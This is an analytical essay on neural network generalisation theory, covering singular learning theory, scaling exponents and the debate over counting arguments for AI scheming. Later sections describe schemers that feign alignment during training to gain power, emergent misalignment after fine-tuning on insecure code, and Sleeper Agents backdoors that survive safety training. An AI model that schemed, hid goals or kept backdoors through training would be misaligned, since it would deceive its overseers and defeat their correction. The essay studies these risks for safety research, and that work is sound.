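Nobody can calculate the matrix until the network has been trained, because it depends on the slopes of the network's outputs for both training and test inputs throughout the run. The theorem therefore can't be used to forecast the test outputs, and after training it would be easier to run the network on the test inputs. The theorem also doesn't imply that the test outputs are correct.

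Litman and Guo explain benign overfitting as label noise that stays in the reservoir. This is hard to reconcile with interpolation, because the reservoir contains errors that training has left in place. A network that fits every label has no training errors left, so the noise it has fitted must have passed through the signal channel. For such noise, they argue separately that a real pattern pushes the weights the same way at every step, while noise mostly cancels out, leaving a steady push that is smaller by a factor of about √n (100 for 10,000 examples). But the proof assumes that replacing two training examples hardly changes the relevant part of the gradient, and a theory of generalisation ought to explain something close to this kind of stability.

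They also derive a version of Adam that updates a weight only if the square of its average gradient over a batch of b examples is greater than the variance of the gradient divided by b − 1. They report that this made grokking five times faster. The method may well be useful, but its success is only indirect evidence for their account of ordinary training.

### Predicting the exponents of language models

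Kernel theory gives a simple explanation of power-law learning curves. With n examples, a kernel learns roughly the n modes with the largest eigenvalues, so the error is roughly the size of the part of the target in the remaining modes. If that part shrinks as n^(−0.3), so does the error, provided there is no noise and the eigenvalues fall quickly enough. The exponent therefore depends on the data, as experiments suggest. But language models learn features, so they have no fixed set of modes from which to calculate their exponents.

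In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) start from two measurements of text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance t between them, roughly as t^(−β). Uncertainty about the next token falls towards a floor as the number of preceding tokens t grows, and the excess above that floor shrinks roughly as t^(−γ).

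A training set of P tokens contains random correlations of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect real ones only if t^(−β) is larger than this. The longest usable context is therefore about P^(1/(2β)) tokens. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its loss above the floor is this length raised to the power −γ, which is

P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much text should reduce the loss above the floor by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141 and a reduction of about 28%. They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, about 0.013 for the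 stories and 0.025 for Wikipedia. On the stories, the agreement held when they fitted up to 10 of the first 12 points of the learning curve.

They also tested the theory in more detail by measuring the loss separately for each context length. The resulting curves look very different, but the theory predicts that they will coincide when rescaled by powers of the context length that depend only on β and γ. The rescaled curves nearly coincided, although for one type of transformer a β of 0.6 to 0.7 seemed to work better than the measured 0.88.

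Cagnetta and colleagues correctly say that their formula has no free parameters, but this overstates its independence from training. Nobody can measure γ by counting, because most long sequences of words occur only once, so they estimated it from the losses of trained language models. The prediction of how loss falls with more data therefore uses measurements of how loss falls with more context. Several types of model gave similar values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text. On the Wikipedia text, the correlations followed two different power laws, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the one for distances up to about 32 tokens, the range that mattered for their training sets.

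The theory covers only the effect of more data when neither network size nor computing budget is a limit, and it doesn't predict the floor. It also assumes that the model learns quickly within the usable context, which Cagnetta and colleagues expect to be false for kernels and shallow networks. Simon and colleagues cite this work as recent progress but list predicting exponents as an open problem. In the experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest language models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

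## Singular learning theory

Fixed-kernel models approximate a network's output as a linear function of small changes in its weights. This approximation hides the fact that the weight settings that compute a given function often form curves and surfaces in weight space. Singular learning theory starts from that fact. Sumio Watanabe, of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, developed the theory using algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations.

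The theory describes a Bayesian learner that starts with a prior over weights. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each setting of the weights by the probability that setting gives to the training data, then rescales the results to sum to one. It predicts by averaging over this new distribution, called the posterior.

### Why a bell curve fails

Classical statistics approximates the posterior with a narrow bell curve around the single best setting of the weights. The bell is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply.

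The bell-curve approximation fails for the network f(x) = abx when the correct function is zero. The loss is then proportional to a²b², which is zero wherever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form a cross. At the centre of the cross the loss has no curvature in any direction, so the bell curve would be infinitely wide. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls such models singular and notes that almost all models with layers or hidden variables are singular.

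### The learning coefficient

Watanabe replaces the bell curve with a volume, the share of the prior held by weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible value. He measures how quickly this share shrinks as ε falls. For a single weight w drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a loss of w² is below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so the share is ε^(1/2). For a loss of w⁴, it is ε^(1/4). The exponent is the learning coefficient, λ.

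| Loss | Share of settings with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 3.2% | 1/4 |
| a² + b² | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 |
| a²b² | 5.6% | 0.8% | 1/2 |

The general law for small ε is

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that is usually much less important than λ. It is 2 for a²b² and 1 for the other rows. If the loss is a simple bowl in d weights, λ is d/2, so we can think of 2λ as an effective number of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, give another interpretation. If we already know a setting with a small error, λ is the number of additional bits we need to specify one with half that error.

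### Free energy and expected loss

The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the quantity behind the random-weights bound. Watanabe proves that for n training examples it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest achievable loss per example. The second term appears because n examples rule out most settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The remaining settings have a share of about n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of this is λ ln n.

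The same formula, applied to separate regions of weight space, predicts which one the posterior will favour. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 20, while region B has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 100. With 10,000 examples, F is about 5,284 for A and 5,921 for B, so nearly all the probability is in A. With 100,000 examples, F is about 51,230 for A and 51,151 for B, so nearly all of it is in B. The two values of F are equal at about 91,000 examples, and another thousand examples make B roughly 9,000 times as probable as A. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes in what a Bayesian learner has learned, which its users call phase transitions. When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the smaller λ. *Patterning* (2026) uses this principle to explain which of several algorithms a network learns.

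The second main result follows from the first. The expected loss on the next example is the increase in F from n examples to n + 1, which is about

L + λ/n.

A network with λ = 1,000 trained on 50,000 examples should therefore have a loss only 0.02 above the best it could achieve. Classical theory would set λ to half the number of weights. For a million weights, that gives an excess loss of 10, which is more than the total loss of 2.3 from guessing uniformly among ten classes.

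The generalisation gap, meaning the expected difference between test and training loss, is distinct from this excess. Watanabe shows that it equals 2ν/n, where ν is a second quantity that depends on how much predictions vary across the posterior. Both results assume that examples are independent and that the loss is a smooth (strictly, analytic) function of the weights. ReLU networks don't meet the smoothness assumption. Both results also need a technical condition, which holds if some setting of the weights describes the source of the data exactly.

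### Skalse's counterexample

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on generalisation, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that these theorems don't explain why neural networks generalise. The popular explanation is that the posterior favours a small λ, a small λ means a simple function, and simple functions generalise. Skalse objected to the second step because whether a small λ goes with a simple function depends on the parameter-function map, and the theorems hold for almost any map.

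His counterexample is a learner with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree four. After a correction that he made in response to a comment, it amounts to

f(x) = w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅ + w₆w₇w₈w₉x + w₁₀w₁₁w₁₂x² + w₁₃w₁₄x³ + w₁₅x⁴.

The only training example is x = 1 with the answer 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and the constant is simpler. But the constant requires five weights to multiply to exactly 1, whereas x⁴ fixes only w₁₅, and the other weights can make the remaining products zero in many ways. Skalse concluded that x⁴ has the lower λ, so the learner is biased towards the more complex function. He added that the same problem would arise with 500,000 weights and 50,000 examples.

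The details aren't quite right. By Watanabe's rules for combining coefficients, each of the five terms contributes 1/2 whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so λ is 5/2 for both functions. Only the multiplicity differs, at 7 for the constant and 11 for x⁴. The learner still favours x⁴ at small enough tolerances, but only because of the logarithmic factor, which changes slowly.

A smaller example illustrates his point using λ directly. Suppose a learner has two weights and computes f(x) = a³ + bx⁴. Near the constant function, where a = 1 and b = 0, both weights must be accurate, and λ is 1. Near x⁴, where a = 0 and b = 1, a can vary a lot because cubing a small number makes it tiny, and λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. For a tolerance of one in a million, the region around x⁴ has a few hundred times the volume of the one around the constant.

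### Replies to the criticism

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, agreed that such learners exist. He replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights in a particular model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Refining the weights can be easy even when the function is complicated.

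Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with too many weights can generalise at all, when classical theory seems to penalise every weight. He thought the theory came close to answering this, since λ can be far below half the number of weights. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. He said the theory was far from answering this, though he had met people who wrongly believed it had. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. The confusion persists in the published summary of a later talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, which credits the theory with explaining why networks generalise.

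Murfet did claim some progress on the second question, since the theory reduces it to asking why L, λ and ν are low for neural networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reduction is not trivial, but thought that studying the parameter-function map directly would lead to an answer sooner.

Other commenters called the polynomial example pathological. In the polynomial learner, the ways of changing the weights without changing the function are much the same everywhere, whereas in a ReLU network some exist only when the function is simple. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces, and if two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them can slide along without changing the function. Another commenter considered a network with four hidden units that learns a function needing only three. The spare unit can be switched off or take over part of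 another unit's contribution in many ways, and this freedom, which is absent when the function needs all four units, lowers λ.

These are good reasons to expect λ to be lower for simpler functions in real networks, and Skalse thought this was almost certainly true. But they are facts about neural networks that the theorems don't include, so they have to be added separately. As with every other prior, the theory also has to assume that real tasks have simple targets.

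### Measuring λ in trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large image classifier, so researchers estimate it. Lau and colleagues define a local learning coefficient, which counts only the weight settings near one trained network w*. They estimate it by adapting a method from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). They sample weights near w*, favouring those with low training loss, and calculate

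λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss of the samples − loss of w*).

With 50,000 examples, the first factor is about 4,621. If the samples' average loss is 0.1 higher than the trained network's loss, the estimate is about 462. For losses with a single weight, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell to zero. But these comparisons change only training settings, on one dataset and one architecture, so they can't show whether λ explains why digits are easier than photographs.

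The estimate also resembles the sharpness measures in Jiang and colleagues' study, since it depends on how much the loss rises when the weights change. The true λ has an advantage over sharpness because it stays the same when we rescale the weights without changing the function. The estimate doesn't fully have this property, because the method keeps the samples near w* by penalising their ordinary distance from it, and that distance changes when we rescale the weights.

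The chosen strength of this penalty affects the result. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the samples must spread far enough to cover the region around the trained network, but not so far that they reach other solutions. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the coefficient of a region equals the lowest local coefficient within it, so a region that is too large can lower λ but not raise it.

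Researchers can check estimates of the local learning coefficient only where they know the true value. Lau and colleagues found their method accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses such networks as a benchmark for sampling methods, with known coefficients for both the most degenerate solutions and more typical ones. Far fewer exact values are known for non-linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists a few families with exact results and adds an upper bound for three-layer networks with smooth activation functions. The results on linear networks are encouraging but don't establish that the estimates for ResNet18 are accurate.

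During training, estimates of λ sometimes jump, apparently as a network develops new internal structure. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), research tracking these jumps is mostly limited to fairly small networks, and its validation is preliminary.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, note that the local coefficient had been linked to generalisation only empirically. They prove that, at a local minimum of the true error, the number of independent directions in which the error curves is at most 2λ. They also bound the number of different functions that weights near the best solution can produce, ignoring differences below a certain size. This bound depends on λ but not explicitly on the number of weights, and it doesn't require Bayesian learning. It applies only around weights that already have the lowest possible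 true error, so it can't explain how training reaches them.

### How much data is enough

Watanabe's formulas become exact as the number of examples goes to infinity. Skalse considered this limit uninteresting, because classical theory already implies that any model of finite capacity generalises with enough data. Murfet answered that experiments are needed to find out when the formulas start to work, and said that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well on small datasets in simple models.

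The blog post *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* gives an example in which reaching the limit would take far too much data. A network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and 256 weights has to learn the zero function. Setting the 128 output weights to zero is enough, whatever the other weights are, and the true λ is 64. But most of the ways the network's output can differ from zero have very little effect on the loss. If one of them adds only 10^(−12), detecting it takes about a trillion examples. The effective λ is therefore far below 64 at any realistic amount of data. The post predicts that it grows roughly as the square of ln n, and a sampling experiment agreed, though the author warns that such sampling is "notoriously finicky".

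Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on the theory, disputes that the data required must grow exponentially with a network's width. He gives examples of two-layer networks whose λ stops depending on width. These examples limit how far the objection generalises, but they don't make the formula work for the tanh network.

Measured learning curves also suggest that the limit is often out of reach. If λ is fixed, the excess loss falls as 1/n on every dataset, so ten times as much data removes 90% of it. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments on a collection of short stories, ten times as much text removed only about 35%. An effective λ that grows as n^0.8 would give an excess that falls as n^(−0.2), which is much closer to the measured result. But the theory would then have to predict how the effective λ grows, which can't be derived from the true coefficient.

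### From Bayesian learning to SGD

The theorems describe an average over the posterior, whereas SGD produces a single network. *Math for AI safety* calls the theory exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to SGD. Watanabe's results show that, in a singular model, choosing the single parameter setting that best fits the training data gives a lower training loss than Bayesian learning but a higher test loss, because the many nearly optimal settings provide more ways to fit the noise.

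Skalse didn't press this objection, since he believes that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. Murfet thought the two differed more than Skalse did. The experiments with random sampling support Murfet, at least for small training sets.

Another mismatch is that the theory's phase transitions happen as the number of examples grows, while the jumps in estimated λ happen during training on a fixed dataset. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking, the delayed improvement on new data. The free-energy formula can predict which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer for a given number of examples, but not when SGD will switch solutions, because it contains no training steps.

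### A theorem that covers bad learners too

Singular learning theory seems to meet Hubinger's requirement, because it predicts that networks generalise. It makes the same prediction for the two-weight learner f(x) = a³ + bx⁴. With 1,000 examples, the expected excess loss is about 0.001 if the correct function is the constant and 0.0007 if it is x⁴. Both predictions can be true even though the learner prefers x⁴ after seeing only the point (1, 1), which is the wrong choice if the constant is correct.

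Hubinger's requirement is therefore too easy to satisfy if the model may assume unlimited data. A useful version has to require the model to predict the error at the amounts of data people train on, where many functions still fit the training examples and the inductive bias determines which one the network learns. Watanabe's theorems remain true as statements about the limit, but they can't be used to predict which of these functions the network will learn.

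## Behaviour outside the training distribution

Hubinger's requirement covers only new examples from the same source as the training examples. People also use formal models to predict what networks will do in conditions that training never included. A formal model's success at predicting ordinary test error supports these predictions much less than it seems to.

Suppose a network learns from examples whose inputs lie between 0 and 10, and the correct output always equals the input. At least three simple functions fit:

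| Function | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −3 |
| x without its sign | 2 | 3 |
| x, or zero if x is negative | 2 | 0 |

Test examples with x between 0 and 10 cannot distinguish these functions, however many are used, because all three have zero error on them. But formal models that predict the same test error can predict different outputs at x = −3. A prior based on program length favours the first function, which has the shortest formula. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant terms needs only one hidden unit for the third function and two for each of the others, so a prior that favours few active units predicts an output of 0 at x = −3.

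Test error on the training distribution limits the error on a new distribution if the two aren't too different. If no input is more than c times as common in the new distribution as in the training distribution, the new error is at most c times the old error, because each mistake becomes at most c times as common. Suppose a network fails only on one kind of input, which makes up 0.1% of the training distribution and 50% of the new one. Then c is 500, and the error rises from 0.1% to 50%. If the new distribution contains inputs that never occur in the training distribution, the old error implies no limit on the new error.

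Capacity bounds, PAC-Bayes bounds and the eigenvalue formula for kernels all average the error over a single data distribution, so they don't cover a change of distribution. A distribution over functions gives predictions for every possible input, but ordinary test examples can only check those predictions within the range of inputs they cover.

### Networks that match on test data and differ elsewhere

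In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the random order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

The researchers then used sentence pairs to test whether the copies had learned grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A network that predicts that one sentence implies another whenever they contain the same words gets every such pair wrong, but it can still do well on ordinary pairs if sentences that share words usually do imply each other.

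*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 copies, one that used grammar and one that relied on something close to a list of the words. It cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the two groups lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. McCoy and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation, that a learner with a weak inductive bias favours many solutions equally.

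A formula that predicts only the test error can't reproduce this result. A distribution over functions could, if it predicted how many copies would end up in each group. If it gave word-matching rules a probability of 70%, between about 61 and 79 of the 100 copies should use them. Predicting that split would be a much harder test than predicting an accuracy of 84%. The calculation would have to start from BERT's existing weights, because the copies began training from those rather than from random ones.

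*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The paper reports underspecification in image recognition, language processing and several medical applications.

Performance under new conditions is still often predictable. Belrose and Pope say experiments by John Miller and colleagues on a wide range of tasks show that training performance predicts test performance even when the test set looks fairly different. A commenter pointed out that the experiments seem to compare accuracy on an ordinary test set, not training accuracy, with accuracy on a different test set. That is still evidence that better networks tend to stay better when conditions change. But it can't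 explain the differences between McCoy and colleagues' copies, which all had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test set.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts on the left of each level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the network often steered the character past it to the end of the level.

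A replication in *CoinRun* (2023) used 100,000 training levels. In the test, the network collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 points may come only from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their network with a player that ignored the coin and ran into it only by accident. Their network missed the coin slightly less often than such a player would, so it may have had a weak tendency to go to it.

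The network ignored the coin less often when the coin appeared in random places more often during training. One commenter on the counting-arguments essay noted that placing the coin randomly in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for a network to find coins placed anywhere.

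Suppose the coin is in a random place in 2% of training levels, and a network that only goes right still collects 59% of those coins. The network fails in about 0.8% of all training levels, but it would fail in 41% of levels if every coin were in a random place. Two networks whose performance on the training levels differs by less than one percentage point can therefore behave very differently in new conditions.

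The commenter argued that the success of this correction wasn't obvious in advance. A vast number of rules collect the coin in the altered training levels but do something strange in other levels, and counting all rules equally would predict one of those. A prior that favours short descriptions predicts the correction, because a list of exceptions to "go right" grows with each altered level. If each exception takes 30 bits and a rule for finding the coin takes 300 bits more than "go right", the coin rule is shorter once there are more than ten altered levels.

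The description-length prior also predicts that the effect of altered levels depends on their number rather than their percentage, so adding a million ordinary levels should make no difference. Experiments could test this. Reinforcement learning might behave differently, because the additional levels reduce the share of the reward that depends on finding the coin.

Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way humans want. Another commenter objected that the bias has nothing to do with what humans want. On this view, engineers notice that a network has learned the wrong rule, guess which variation the data lacked, and add it. CoinRun fits this description well, since the network learned the intended rule only after people varied the coin's position.

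### Emergent misalignment

Additional training on a narrow task can also change behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code, without the user being told that the code was insecure. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

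The training data fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave badly in general. The broad rule could take fewer bits to describe because the narrow one needs an extra condition limiting it to programming. But how complex each rule is for the model depends on what the model already represents, so description lengths in a standard programming language can't establish which rule is simpler for it.

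Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, measured this preference for broad over narrow solutions in trained models. They trained models on harmful medical advice and produced a narrow solution by penalising changes in the model's answers on other topics. The broad solution reached a lower loss for the same size of weight change, and random changes to its weights did less damage. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model moved towards the broad solution.

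These measurements are closely related to the norms and sharpness measures in earlier sections and share a weakness with them, since both can depend on how the network scales its weights. They also describe an effect that was already known. Better evidence would come from measuring the two solutions for a new dataset, then predicting whether ordinary training on it will have narrow or broad effects.

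### The strict and hazy counts of schemers

The largest claims about behaviour in new conditions concern scheming. A schemer is an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can gain power later. It therefore behaves well on the training data and on any test that resembles them. The strict counting argument that Carlsmith describes in his report runs as follows:

1. An AI that isn't a schemer needs fairly specific goals to get a high reward.
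2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because pretending to be well behaved serves nearly all of them.
3. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that get a high reward.
4. So, other things equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, since SGD might favour one kind of AI over the other. He relies more on what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer with a high reward, and he knows of no strong reason to think that SGD's inductive biases favour the alternatives. He therefore gives the possibility of a schemer substantial weight, though he admits that this reasoning is "not especially principled".

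Belrose and Pope claim that both arguments fail in the same way as the overfitting count. They say the hazy version only makes the set of possibilities vaguer, and that someone could equally say a network has many ways to overfit and still fit its training data. In the comments, Belrose called the count of schemers "just as obviously invalid" as the count of functions.

The parody shows that this form of argument is unreliable, but it doesn't show that schemers are rare. A low test error rules out overfitting, because an overfitted network gives wrong answers on ordinary test examples, but it isn't evidence against scheming, because a schemer answers those examples correctly.

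### A count that predicts both generalisation and scheming

Hubinger replied that a count over algorithms is sound and predicts that networks generalise, but is still compatible with scheming. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explained this in a comment on the essay by pointing out that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness". A program that ends after "is" can take its goal from whatever random bits come next in memory, and on this argument a schemer could have nearly any goal.

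Some invented numbers show how the count works. Take strings of 10,000 bits, and suppose a program capable of planning takes 5,000 of them.

- A description of the intended goal takes another 200 bits. The remaining 4,800 are free, so 2^4,800 strings contain the intended program.
- A schemer leaves its goal to chance but needs 50 bits for the reasoning that makes it behave well in training. So 2^4,950 strings contain a schemer, which is 2^150 times as many.

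Neither program needs more bits as the training set grows, whereas a table of memorised answers needs more for each example. The count therefore predicts both good test performance and frequent scheming. But if the schemer's reasoning takes 300 bits instead of 50, the intended program is 2^100 times as common as the schemer. The prediction of scheming depends entirely on two lengths that nobody has measured, in a language that may have little to do with neural networks. Hubinger himself said that he had no airtight argument that deception is likely, and many of the assumptions could be wrong.

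Belrose and Pope also reject this calculation's assumption that a network stores its goal in a separate place. Training usually works better when it adjusts a whole network for its task than when it assembles reusable parts, and a planner that could serve any goal would have to store a lot of information irrelevant to its current one. They prefer to treat goals as descriptions of behaviour. If they are right, the network has no separate place for random bits to fill. Under Huemer's version of the principle of indifference, counting goals might be legitimate if goals explained behaviour, but not if they were descriptions that people derived from the behaviour afterwards.

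They add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. Byrnes argued that a schemer also has to keep track of both the truth and its story, which takes more computation, so a prior that penalises running time counts against scheming. He thought this evidence might be extremely weak for a powerful AI, which we would already assume can plan and deceive. He also accepted that the counts provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think this kind of scheming isn't realistic.

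### Whether anyone counted functions

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, called the comparison with overfitting a straw man. He doubted that any serious argument for scheming had assumed a uniform distribution over functions. He said that people making earlier arguments had tried to estimate the complexity of different goals, which is why they nearly always mentioned "bits".

One of the essay's authors replied by citing a talk in which Hubinger sorts well-behaved AIs into three kinds. A "Christ" has exactly the goals its developers intended, a "Luther" looks up those goals in some outside source, and a "Pascal" behaves well only because it expects to gain by it. Hubinger says there is essentially one Christ, several Luthers, and a huge number of Pascals. The author argued that these numbers would be irrelevant unless Hubinger were assuming that the members of each kind are about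 equally likely.

Greenblatt agreed that the talk was sloppy. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so there can't be only one Christ in weight space. But he thought Hubinger was trying to estimate how many bits it takes to pick out each kind of model among a network's possible starting weights, and that this could yield a better argument.

In his own version, a planning network must predict many long-term outcomes to perform well, but it needs only one quantity that closely tracks its reward. If training picked one of these predictions more or less at random to serve as the network's goal, the goal would more likely be a long-term outcome than the reward. Greenblatt noted that this argument assumes that the network has a separate slot for its goal and reasons explicitly about how to do well in training.

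He seems right that the more careful arguments don't count functions uniformly. The parody therefore doesn't apply to them, but they need evidence about the prior they use instead. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that only a vanishing fraction of the weight settings that produce a superintelligent AI would make it friendly. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produced many such animals with legs. The outcome depends on the process that selects from the possibilities, and the author thought nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that reliably selects friendly AI.

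### Predictions that could separate these views

Belrose challenged Hubinger to make his argument with the Gaussian process that describes very wide random networks. Hubinger said he liked exactly this kind of count, but that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception.

A much smaller calculation is possible with the two-input threshold unit from the section on random weights. Let x₂ be a cue that is always 0 in training, and let the correct answer be x₁. Four functions fit the training data and differ only when the cue is 1:

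| Behaviour when the cue is 1 | Uniform count of functions | Random weights that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Still copies x₁ | 25% | 38% |
| Always outputs 1 | 25% | 33% |
| Always outputs 0 | 25% | 28% |
| Reverses x₁ | 25% | 0% |

Gradient descent gives a third answer. The weight on the cue never changes during training, because its input is always 0, while the other weights grow as the unit becomes more confident. Suppose training ends with w₁ = 10 and b = −5, and the weight on the cue was initialised from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The cue then changes the output in fewer than one in a million runs. All three calculations are consistent with a test error of zero, but an experiment with a few hundred runs could easily distinguish them.

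The same method could test the disagreement about scheming on larger networks. Researchers could design tasks in which two rules fit all the training data, and the rule with the shorter description changes behaviour suddenly when a cue appears. Most networks should learn the shorter rule if description length is a good guide, and the other rule if Belrose and Pope are right about the preference for smooth functions. Repeating the experiment with larger networks would also show whether needing additional computation becomes less of a disadvantage for a rule as networks grow, as one commenter on the essay argued.

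Another experiment could look for the goal slot. If a network has one, changing the part that represents the goal should smoothly redirect all its planning towards the new goal. Belrose and Pope's account predicts that such a change would usually just damage the network's performance.

Hubinger considers his *Sleeper Agents* experiments the strongest evidence on whether training removes deceptive reasoning. He and his colleagues trained language models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, then gave them ordinary safety training. In the large models, the deceptive reasoning survived. Alex Turner objected that the researchers had trained this behaviour in directly, and that deceptive reasoning which arises on its own, in service of some other goal, might respond differently to training. The experiment also didn't measure how often training produces deception, which is the subject of the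 counting arguments, but only whether deception persists once it exists.
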